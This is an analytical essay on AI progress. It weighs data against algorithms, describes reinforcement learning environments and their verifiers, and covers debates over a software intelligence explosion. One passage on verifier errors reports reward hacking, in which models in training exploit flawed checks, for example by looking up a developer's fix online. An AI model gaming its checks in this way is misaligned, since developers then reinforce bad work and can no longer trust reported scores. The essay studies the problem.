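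Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on datasets, and they left data out of the 3,360 figure because they considered the published estimates too uncertain. A reader discussing the LessWrong post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* suggested that the threefold gap between 6,930 and 22,000 might be an upper limit on what data had contributed in 11 years, but doubted that the limit was real. A co-author of the Gundlach paper replied that the team had not attributed the gap to data, and that their measure uses loss, not performance on useful tasks. The gap is also an unstable measure. It is 6.5-fold in the current version of the paper, and it includes errors in the extrapolation as well as innovations that nobody counted.

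### The case that data did most of the work

The post reproduces an essay by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who wants forecasters to add data to the usual two terms, compute and algorithms. He argues that few algorithmic changes between 2022 and 2024 had much effect, while developers moved from barely filtered web pages to text written or selected to teach particular skills. His main example is Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its design and training procedure are nearly identical to those of Llama 2, but it performs far better.

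The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of data quality. As Millidge says, Qwen3's dataset is also bigger, and training a similar network on more tokens takes more compute. Some of the improvement therefore comes from ordinary scaling.

Millidge compares the gains to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores during the 20th century. Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which prepared it for similar tests, but Llama 2 would probably be better at predicting obscure forum posts from 2008. This helps explain how studies can reach different conclusions about data. Exam-style text may greatly raise benchmark scores but barely improve the prediction of ordinary web pages, so a study based on loss could miss much of the gain. Forecasters can also infer less from benchmark trends, since better data for tested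 skills may do little to improve performance on work that no benchmark covers.

Ho finds the argument for data plausible partly because algorithms seem to have changed too little to explain the gains in efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the newer model's software would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks are broadly similar. He thinks the strongest evidence for data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's measured ability with 3% of the training compute.

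That thirtyfold saving leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, as do most estimates of software progress. Like other copying, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability but, as Ho notes, doesn't by itself make a higher level reachable. Forecasts of frontier capabilities should therefore give little weight to this part of measured progress.

Ho also doubts that better data can account for the measured progress, because some studies still find very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. Ho and colleagues, for example, removed models that had learned from a teacher model. This is good evidence that distillation does not explain their result, but weaker evidence against better data in general, because the remaining models could still have benefited from better filtering, a better mixture of sources, or training text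 closer to the test.

A further check compares models trained with similar compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. Ho converts the difference into a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, or about 30 to 3,000 times over five years. Both models are transformers, so the switch from LSTMs explains none of this gain. The other innovations in the account by Gundlach and colleagues amount to a factor of about ten (3.7 × 2.6). That leaves a factor of 3 to 300 for better data, distillation, later training stages and algorithms introduced after 2023. The calculation is only a rough guide because it combines a loss measure with an exam score, but it suggests that growing compute budgets cannot be the whole explanation.

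Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, reached a similar view by listing what had improved. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and the corrected balance of parameters and tokens, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He treats four other kinds of progress separately: handling longer texts, fitting software to particular chips, better data, and changes that can't sensibly be expressed as savings in compute, such as reasoning.

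Byrnes warns that it is easy to double-count gains from fitting software to chips. Suppose a company buys more chips, finds that communication delays leave them idle more often, and fixes the problem. An engineer may call the fix a 1.5-fold software gain. A forecaster who has already counted the new chips at full efficiency would count that gain twice by adding the engineer's figure. Byrnes suspects that something like this inflates the estimate of about four times a year that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave in 2025.

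Byrnes checks his breakdown against nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction. He divides the reduction as follows.

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better fit between software and chips | 2.5 |
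| Better data | 8 |

Excluding hardware, data accounts for about 45% of the 100-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes makes clear that the factor of 8 for data is a guess, and the factors multiply to exactly 600, so the total isn't evidence for any one of them. The guess is reasonable because GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on a carefully selected set of educational pages. Changing only the dataset would test the guess directly.

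### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Millidge proposed that test for larger models. A researcher would use an old and a new training recipe to train models on an old and a new dataset, with the same compute each time, and compare the four results. If the new dataset helps both recipes much more than the new recipe helps on either dataset, most of the progress came from data. He said he would bet heavily that the datasets matter more.

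Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a larger version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on a much larger crawl of the web. UltraFineWeb's creators filtered the pages with a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

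Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and the best model size for each combination. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not compare losses, because a model has an advantage in predicting text from the dataset it was trained on. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. Data therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

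The two factors multiply to 44, but Patel and Han estimate that changing both together gives a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only 15 times over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Both findings can be true, since effects that add up in test scores need not multiply when converted into compute. A forecaster who multiplied the separate figures would still overstate past progress almost threefold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among algorithms.

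This is the most direct evidence available, but several features of the experiment favour data over algorithms. Its largest run used about one thirty-thousandth of the compute of GPT-3. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb lower-quality text and needs much more of it. A frontier developer who filtered as strictly would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. Small runs also fail to show the benefit of algorithms that keep very large runs stable or reduce the compute needed to process long texts. Even the oldest recipe tested is a transformer, so the comparison excludes the switch to transformers, which was the largest scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues found.

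Other features of the study make data look less important than it may be. All the training was pretraining, and most of the datasets were selected from the same web archive. Patel and Han tested neither synthetic text nor examples from paid experts, the kinds of data that laboratories have added most deliberately in recent years.

The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a dataset that adds scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions to web text, did worse than the older and much smaller OpenWebText. The ten benchmarks consist mainly of questions in ordinary English, so wider coverage does little to raise a dataset's score. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of programming or legal work.

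A more informative experiment would repeat the grid at several larger scales to test whether the advantage of new data shrinks as models grow. It would include expert and synthetic data, count the compute used to generate the synthetic data, and score the models on a wide range of tasks. Only the large laboratories could easily afford to run this near the frontier, and they may already know much of the answer from their own tests.

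Knowing exactly what share of past progress came from better data would not be enough to predict how much of that progress automated researchers could repeat. Some data improvements, such as the filter behind UltraFineWeb, come from research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that automated researchers could find improvements of this kind by training small models on different selections of text and keeping whatever worked. Data progress might then speed up along with the rest of AI research. But Patel and Han note that selecting from a fixed archive can yield only a finite amount of improvement, so faster research would also exhaust it sooner. Data bought from experts depends instead on money and people's time.

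## Reinforcement learning environments and verifiers as the scarce input

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training text by attempting tasks, and the developer supplies the tasks and a way to score the results. More chips let the model make more attempts, but they do not by themselves produce new tasks or reliable scores. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that a lack of realistic environments will soon severely limit this kind of training. Mechanize has a financial interest in this claim because it sells such environments, but researchers at AI laboratories describe similar difficulties.

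### How a model learns from scored attempts

An environment determines what a model can do, such as run code or click buttons, and what happens when it does. A task adds a prompt that states a goal and a verifier that scores each attempt. (Many people call a package with a single task an environment.) Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe one environment that imitates Excel. The model receives raw sales data and has to build a table of revenue by region, and the verifier compares the result with a reference solution.

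The model attempts the same task many times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. The training algorithm compares the attempts' scores and adjusts the parameters to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

A task is useful only within a range of difficulty. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but at a success rate of 0.1% the chance is 6%. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. A task the model never solves may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. The model may also learn to solve it after training on easier ones, so buyers want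 tasks of varying difficulty.

### What compute supplies and what the verifier supplies

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu estimated in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that each attempt at a difficult task used about 100,000 tokens, and they expected this to rise to half a million within a year. At that length, 64 attempts at one task would produce 32 million tokens. Making 64 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks would produce 3.2 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Chinchilla was trained on. With 9.4 million tasks, the total would match Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the whole stock of public text.

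The tokens a model generates during reinforcement learning yield very little new information. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so 64 attempts at a task the model solves half the time yield at most 64 bits from 32 million tokens. At a success rate of 2%, they yield about nine. A verifier that gives partial marks adds more, but a developer can't keep extracting information from a task the model has mastered. The token count D in the Chinchilla formula is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn this way. The number and variety of tasks and the accuracy of their verifiers matter more.

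Developers also keep successful attempts and use them as ordinary training text. This needs only one good attempt per task, which helps where a reliable verifier is hard to build. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, laboratories use records of earlier runs in several stages of later training.

SemiAnalysis also describes imitation websites as one-time purchases that laboratories reuse for future models. The tasks set on those websites don't last as long. Once a model solves a task nearly every time, it stops learning from that task, and the developer needs a harder one. By contrast, a better model can still learn from an old archive of web text.

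### Who builds environments and what they cost

Specialised startups build many of the environments. One of them, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million in July 2026, and its backers include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Older data companies such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples, now sell environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that the advantage of these older companies is that "they have the guys". Laboratories have also moved more of the work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

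Companies that make business software know their products best, and some work with AI labs, as Benchling does with Anthropic on biology. Others resist, such as Amazon, which blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

The first reinforcement learning environments covered mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, has since become a major area of growth. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at the data supplier Scale AI, who said more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from perhaps less than a quarter six months earlier.

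The prices below come from SemiAnalysis for the first row and from Barber and Denain's interviews for the rest.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality imitation of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Ordinary task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Especially complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| Contract with a laboratory | often six or seven figures a quarter |
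| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Mechanize describes how it makes its own tasks on a page for job applicants. One engineer invents the task, builds the verifier and tests both, which takes about a week. AI agents already write most of the code. The engineer spends the most time on quality assurance, repeatedly running current models on the task and reading what they did to check that failures reflect a weakness of the model and not a fault in the task. Mechanize has about 35 staff. If each of them finished one task a week for 50 weeks, the company would produce about 1,750 tasks a year.

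### 100,000 tasks in engineer-years

If each task takes one engineer-week, 100,000 tasks take 2,000 engineer-years, assuming 50 working weeks in a year. That is a year of work for 57 companies the size of Mechanize.

If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, which is probably low for San Francisco, the total is $400 million, or $4,000 per task, twice the top of the usual price range. Mechanize must therefore charge more than most suppliers or sell each task to several labs, and the typical task must take much less than a week. At the same wage, $1,000 covers at most ten hours of work, so 100,000 tasks at that price would take at most 500 engineer-years.

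A large laboratory can afford either amount. In September 2025, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to a press report that Barber and Denain cite. A billion dollars would buy 250,000 tasks at $4,000 each. Anthropic spends much more on computing. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion a year on environments would be about a twelfth of what it spends on those uses. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic had only discussed spending the $1 billion and the computing figure includes staff using Claude.

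By the earlier rule for cost-minimising firms, 1% more environments would improve Anthropic's models about a twelfth as much as 1% more compute. But the rule assumes that a laboratory can buy as much as it wants at the going price, and suppliers say it can't. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue growth was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality. Managing experts is harder than finding them, and a laboratory researcher described the difficulty of ensuring that contractors don't just have a language model do the work. If quality control limits supply, a laboratory's spending understates how much it would gain from more good tasks.

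Spending on computing is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. If work on environments had to keep pace, a workforce of 2,000 engineers would need to grow to 32,000 in two years.

### Whether cheap tasks waste compute

Erdil and colleagues, writing for Mechanize, argue that spending on tasks will have to rise with spending on computing. They multiply 500,000 tokens per attempt by an assumed 64 attempts and by $15 per million tokens, the price xAI then charged for Grok 4 output. The result is $480 of computing per task in one training run, or $2,400 if a laboratory uses each task five times across research and production runs. Saving a few hundred dollars on a task would make little sense if a worse task wasted most of that computing. They predicted in August 2025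 that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and that spending per task would rise in proportion to the computing spent on it.

The estimate is proportional to the number of attempts, so using 16 attempts instead of 64 would lower the total from $2,400 to $600. The price of $15 also includes the seller's profit. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. With a similar margin, computing priced at $2,400 on the market would cost the laboratory about $360. Erdil and colleagues use the market price because the laboratory could have sold the same computing to customers. This is a fair assumption for a company that is short of chips, as Anthropic says it is, but less so for one with idle capacity.

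The range of $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain heard around the start of 2026 was still below the prediction. This doesn't refute the prediction, since the year was not over, but it also doesn't support the claim that laboratories had moved to mostly hand-crafted tasks. The broader claim is that tasks and compute are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1. Erdil and colleagues support this claim with the cost calculation and a comparison to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari, but not with a measurement. A laboratory could test it by training the same model on cheap and expensive sets of tasks at several compute budgets.

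### How often verifiers are wrong

A verifier can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. Mechanize gives examples of verifiers rejecting correct work. In one, the verifier checked for a parameter name that the model had no way of knowing. In another, the task required the model to push its work to the main branch. The model copied the code repository and pushed its work to the copy, but the verifier checked only the original and gave the work a score of zero.

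Even carefully screened tests have such faults. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems that were taken from real software projects and checked by human engineers before release. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, even if the 362 problems it did not examine have no faults.

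There are reasons to expect training tasks to be no better than those in SWE-bench Verified, although its error rate does not carry over directly because it is an evaluation, not a training set. In an interview, Mechanize staff said that laboratories pay more per test case for evaluations than for training environments, because training needs so many more test cases. Laboratories also train on the tasks their models often fail, and OpenAI found the high error rate among problems that models often fail.

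Accepting an incorrect attempt does more damage than rejecting a correct one, because the algorithm then reinforces bad work. The table shows the share of accepted attempts that are correct if the verifier accepts every correct attempt and a fixed share of incorrect ones.

| Model's true success rate | 1% of incorrect attempts accepted | 5% of incorrect attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 29% |
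| 10% | 92% | 69% |
| 30% | 98% | 90% |

A verifier that works well on moderately difficult tasks can be nearly useless on the hardest ones, because most of the attempts it accepts there may be wrong. By contrast, a verifier that rejects half of all correct attempts at random mainly wastes compute. If 2% of attempts are correct, it lowers the chance of accepting at least one correct attempt out of 64 from 73% to 47%.

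The table also treats errors as random, but a model in training can learn to exploit them, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may search the web for the solution or find a later version of the code that already contains the developers' fix. Training reinforces tricks that earn a high score, so a flaw that affects 1% of attempts at first may soon affect most of them. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

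Whether something is a mistake is often a matter of judgement. Programs that pass the same tests can differ in how easy they are to maintain. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Mechanize combines tests with a language model that grades against written criteria. Tests are reliable, but the prompt has to specify in detail what they will check. The language model can judge a wider range of solutions, though it may give the same work different scores.

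### Transfer to tasks outside the training set

The number of environments a developer needs depends on how much training on one task improves performance on others. Suppose AI has to learn 1,000 kinds of work, each of which would take 1,000 tasks to learn without any transfer from the others. If training on a task helps with every other kind of work by a fraction t of the amount it helps with its own kind, each kind needs 1,000/(1 + 999t) tasks of its own.

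| Transfer to each other kind of work (t) | Tasks needed in total | Engineer-years at one week per task |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 91,000 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 9,900 | 200 |

Even weak transfer between skills greatly reduces the need for training environments if it extends to all other kinds of work. But transfer is probably strong between related skills and close to zero between distant ones, in which case the reduction is smaller.

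Most of the testimony suggests that transfer is limited. The manager at Scale AI told Kantrowitz there was proof of some generalisation but "there are fundamental limitations". A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks, which are among the easiest to make, improve other abilities less. Forethought also considers generalisation from reinforcement learning fairly limited so far. If it stays limited, automating AI research could require environments for most parts of a researcher's work, including choosing experiments, where examples are scarce.

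Reed goes further and expects AI to gain abilities one at a time. He bases this partly on Mechanize's account of engineers who spend a week on each weakness they find, and on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that laboratories would not build in so many particular skills if they expected models to generalise. He concedes that he may be misjudging the method. Purchases of training environments, such as OpenAI's purchase of hundreds of imitation websites, are consistent with both his view and the opposite one, because a laboratory that believed broad training produces general skill would also buy a broad collection. According to Reed, Dario Amodei takes the optimistic view and compares reinforcement learning with pretraining at the time of GPT-2, when models began to generalise from a wide range of text. Reed finds the analogy weak.

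Companies that sell environments benefit from the belief that every skill needs its own, so their claims warrant some skepticism. A better test would exclude whole kinds of work from training, train on an increasing number of other kinds, and measure whether performance on the excluded work kept rising. Ordinary benchmark scores can't settle whether each skill needs its own environment, because developers may have trained on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark.

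### Tasks that AI systems write

Programs can already generate many tasks by filling templates with new values. Erdil and colleagues expect laboratories to move away from this method because such tasks vary less and teach models less. Language models can write more varied tasks and already do part of this work at Mechanize, but the results are uneven. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many people have AI write imitation websites that are too buggy to use for training.

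Writing a difficult task can be easier than solving it. For example, an AI system can insert a subtle fault into a working program and have another system find it, using the original program as the correct answer. Forethought uses this difference to argue that AI will be able to build environments that teach more than human experts could demonstrate. It notes that human experts already build tasks that train models beyond human level.

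The method works less well where nobody can start from a known answer. If an AI system writes a research problem that no model solves, the problem may be hard or impossible, and a person would ordinarily have to solve it to find out. If the same system also writes the verifier, its misunderstandings can end up in both. Sequoia Capital's talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* claims that, outside exceptions such as mathematics, only people can measure whether frontier models are doing well. Its example is a slide deck, where a model has great difficulty finding its own mistakes. Sequoia is a venture capital firm and the talk promotes environment building, so "only" is probably too strong. But Mechanize's engineers do spend most of their effort on this step, even with AI agents to help them.

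### The stock of tasks as an input to a forecast

A forecaster can treat tasks as a stock that people or AI systems add to and that loses value as models improve:

E (next year) = (1 − δ) × E + B

E is the number of useful tasks, δ is the share of them that become too easy in a year, and B is the number of sound new tasks. Capability depends on E, training compute, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ.

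The numbers in this example are illustrative. A laboratory starts with 100,000 useful tasks, and half of its stock becomes too easy each year. In the first year, 2,000 engineers build 100,000 more, and the number of engineers grows by 50% a year. Compute grows fourfold a year. From the second year on, AI can write the tasks, and the number it writes also grows fourfold a year. People may still have to check each verifier, which takes either 24 hours (60% of an engineer's week) or four hours. Capability starts at 1 and depends equally on compute and tasks.

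| Who builds and who checks | Useful tasks after four years | Capability if σ is 0.5 | Capability if σ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build and check | 510,000 | 10 | 36 |
| AI builds, people check for 24 hours | 830,000 | 16 | 46 |
| AI builds, people check for 4 hours | 4.3 million | 74 | 105 |
| AI builds and checks | 7.3 million | 114 | 137 |

A laboratory that relies on people reaches the capability in the last row about six years later than one that has automated everything if σ is 0.5, and about a year and a half later if σ is 1.

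When checking a task takes 24 hours, automating only the writing raises output per engineer by only two-thirds, however many tasks AI can write, because it saves each engineer just 16 hours a week. When checking takes four hours, people can check every task AI writes in the second and third years, so a forecaster who looked only at the first three years would see no sign of a bottleneck. In the fourth year, AI writes 6.4 million tasks and people can check only 3.4 million.

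The same limit would arrive sooner in a fast takeoff. At four hours per task, 2,000 engineers can check about 83,000 tasks a month, and a laboratory can't hire and train many more engineers within a month. In the growth models, m measured how much the supply of useful data rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. While AI writes fewer tasks than people can check, m could be close to 1. It falls to zero when the checkers reach their limit, unless better software also shortens the checking. In the earlier example, with a fixed stock of data and σ at 0.5, acceleration ended after effective compute grew by 50%. An explosion that began with automated task writing could therefore slow soon after the checkers fell behind.

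People may need to check only a sample of the tasks. A random sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share of faulty verifiers in a batch to within about five percentage points, whether the batch contains 10,000 tasks or ten million. A laboratory could use such samples to reject poor batches and improve the AI system that writes the tasks. But sampling wouldn't identify the faulty tasks outside the sample, and an error rate of a few percent is enough to corrupt training on the hardest tasks. Sampling also requires checkers who can recognise a bad verifier, which becomes harder as the tasks exceed what the checkers could do themselves.

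## Arguments over whether an automated laboratory could make its own data

If people have to check the tasks that AI systems write, the number of checkers limits how much training data a laboratory can make. In a fully automated laboratory, AI would do all the work that people now do to produce data, including the checking. Tom Davidson examined whether this could work in an analysis that Forethought published in September 2026. He looked for a data shortage that would stop a software intelligence explosion and found only shortages that would slow one. His critics think the laboratory would still depend on data from the outside world.

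### Davidson's three phases

Davidson divides future progress into three phases, which he expects to overlap.

| Phase | Main data problem | Davidson's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | few records of skills such as choosing experiments | could delay this phase significantly |
| Software intelligence explosion | no human writing about new methods, and no human examples better than AI's own work | slower, but probably by less than a factor of two |
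| Spread to other work | little data on how people do most jobs | most work automated within about a year in competitive industries |

He discusses the first phase least, though he makes his largest concession about it. He accepts that if reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to build environments for most of a researcher's work or record researchers' screens. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that a lack of human expertise severely limits this work. For example, to train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, his company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire.

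A forecast of when AI research will be automated depends on the first phase, so someone can accept all of Davidson's arguments about the explosion and still expect it to start late.

He defines the start of the explosion as the point when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Because people and AI have different strengths, he guesses that together they might then supply ten times as much research labour as the people could alone. If labour and compute each account for half of progress, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5).

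Davidson expects data to be less of a problem at this stage because the laboratory's AI systems do their research in-house. The laboratory can see where they fail, then have AI write demonstrations, tests and environments for the missing skills. Human experts can help until well into the explosion. He doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much either, because software progress reduces the need for it and a laboratory can reuse one dataset for any number of experiments.

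Davidson does mention that innovations that only pay off in larger training runs are one possible obstacle to the explosion. If software had improved half as fast with training compute held constant, r would be half the usual estimate, which could easily put it below 1. He counts this as a compute bottleneck, not a data bottleneck.

### New methods without a human literature

Davidson estimates that language models train on roughly 100,000 to 1 million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. AI can match human researchers despite this inefficiency because people have written so much about current methods. It learns from millions of posts, billions of lines of code, and environments that developers have built over years.

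Successful research makes this material less useful. Once AI has invented something as important as the transformer, or better programming languages, it has to work with methods no person has written about. It might fall behind people at using these new methods, even if it matches them at using the ones it inherited. Davidson calls the burden of dealing with this a "paradigm tax".

Today's models mastered the transformer by learning from a vast number of tutorials, forum answers and programs that used it in different ways, not by reading the paper that introduced it. Adding AI's own papers to the next training set would therefore not be enough to teach a model new methods. An automated laboratory would have to generate similarly varied material for each one, an expense laboratories don't have today. It could avoid unfamiliar methods instead, but then it would miss some of the best ones.

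The tax disappears once AI can learn a new method from a few examples, and Davidson expects AI to have an advantage over people from then on. No one has long experience with a new method, but thousands of copies of an AI system can practise it at once and share what they learn.

Davidson relies on the explosion to produce the efficient learning method, but one reader of the analysis on Forethought's newsletter doubted that an explosion could get that far. The reader argued that good judgement about a fast-moving field has to come from few examples, so AI may need to learn about as efficiently as people before any explosion can start. Patel (2025) raises the same objection in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He finds it "super implausible" that automated researchers who learn less well than children would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

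A search can find an ability that the searcher lacks, which weakens the objection. Evolution produced human learning without being able to learn anything itself. Automated researchers could propose thousands of learning algorithms, train a small model with each, and keep those that needed the fewest examples. This works best when the candidates resemble methods that people have already described. If the right algorithm is very different, AI would need good judgement where it has the least training data. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) treats the question as open.

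### The human-quality ceiling

The other main factor that Davidson thinks could slow progress is data quality. He uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best data that a developer can easily get from human experts or from things people have made, such as complex software. He admits the concept is vague, but it distinguishes two ways of improving data, one of which may soon run out.

Past improvements raised the quality of training data towards the ceiling. Filtering removes text far below the ceiling, and rewriting produces more text close to it. More recently, developers have paid experts to produce work near the ceiling. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at around $150 an hour, to build financial models as training examples.

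Once an AI system matches the best demonstrations available, a laboratory has no better ones to collect. The system has to produce them itself by thinking about a problem for a long time. A developer then trains the next model to give an equally good answer quickly, and repeats the process with that model. Each round uses compute that the laboratory also needs for experiments and training.

Progress can continue past human level, since models trained in some environments already exceed it. Davidson claims only that quality becomes harder to raise.

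He suspects that the slowdown is small, since data in many areas has been nearing the ceiling for some time and software progress may not have slowed there. This evidence is weak because developers' spending on data rose over the same period. According to Transformer, their payments to outside data suppliers grew to billions of dollars a year within two years. When spending rises that fast, improvement can stay steady even if returns are falling sharply.

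Davidson would be surprised if the two brakes together made the explosion take more than twice as long, but he gives no calculation. The experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributed about two-thirds of recent gains to data. If that share also held for frontier models, and algorithms kept improving as before, the explosion would take twice as long only if gains from data fell to a quarter of their former pace. A drop that large is possible if most past gains from data came from collecting and filtering human work.

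### Whether the handicap is the same at every step

Davidson uses an example to argue that both brakes would slow research without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a lack of human data makes every step take 50% longer, the first step takes six months and the second takes one and a half. The second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

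The growth law for research shows what this argument requires. With a constant k for how productive research is overall, the law becomes

dS/dt = k × R^λ × S^(1−θ)

A constant handicap lowers k, which makes the whole explosion take longer but doesn't change r. A handicap that grows with each improvement raises θ, which lowers r, and progress stops accelerating once r falls to 1. If λ is 1 and r would otherwise be 1.2, a handicap that grows by about 12% with every doubling of software efficiency is enough to lower r to 1.

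Davidson argues that the handicap is equal because neither step can draw on the stock of human data. But replacing that data may take more work in one step than in the other. Suppose AI first needs a set of programming problems a little too hard for people, and later needs examples of research projects that would take a human team ten years. Both are above the ceiling, but the second set takes much more computation to produce and may take longer to check. Better AI makes any given example easier to produce, so the outcome depends on whether the difficulty of the required examples grows faster than AI's ability to make them, which Davidson's argument doesn't settle.

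The handicap also has to grow before it can become constant. At the start of the explosion, human writing covers nearly all the methods in use, but it covers a smaller share as AI replaces those methods. The paradigm tax therefore grows during the early steps, when AI still learns inefficiently. If r is only slightly above 1, progress could slow for a while, even if it accelerates again once AI has better learning methods. Davidson allows for this, since he expects the early stages to be affected most.

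In a footnote, Davidson also considers how r could be higher than the historical estimates. Quality may become steadily harder to raise as it approaches the ceiling, in which case growing difficulty was already slowing past software progress. If the difficulty stopped growing above the ceiling, r would rise and the explosion would accelerate more sharply than expected. He leans towards a single jump in difficulty instead, because extracting existing data and creating new data seem like different activities.

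A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter argues that automated researchers will find training data increasingly hard to improve. By the time AI research is automated, the reader says, laboratories will probably have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments for every kind of office work, so the data will already reflect an enormous effort. This is one of the reader's main reasons for not expecting an explosion driven by software alone.

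### Reed's case for missing records

Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, accepts that AI may automate its own research but denies that superintelligence in other fields would soon follow. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. He thinks an isolated laboratory would raise its scores on its own tests and mistake this for general progress.

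Reed argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that existing text about most jobs offers no practice because it contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Training on it is like training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary with no games. Programming is an exception because the text people left behind is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, AI would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to become as good at programming as it is, and he thinks most other work is in that position today.

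He says more efficient learning doesn't help "if the sum of relevant data is 0". For example, he doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

Reed argues that simulation can't fill the gap either, because some information doesn't exist until people act. He takes from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises the argument that customers reveal what they want through millions of choices in a market. He compares the laboratory to himself preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning, but within five minutes of play his plans have almost nothing to do with the game.

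Reed concludes more from the market argument than it supports. Human entrepreneurs can't know in advance what customers will want either, and they learn from their first sales. AI would have to do the same, which limits how much it could achieve before deployment but doesn't show that it would learn more slowly than people afterwards. An AI that learned quickly from each round of sales could soon be hard to compete with, but each round would still take time, just as a game of Twilight Imperium takes twelve hours however quickly a player learns from it.

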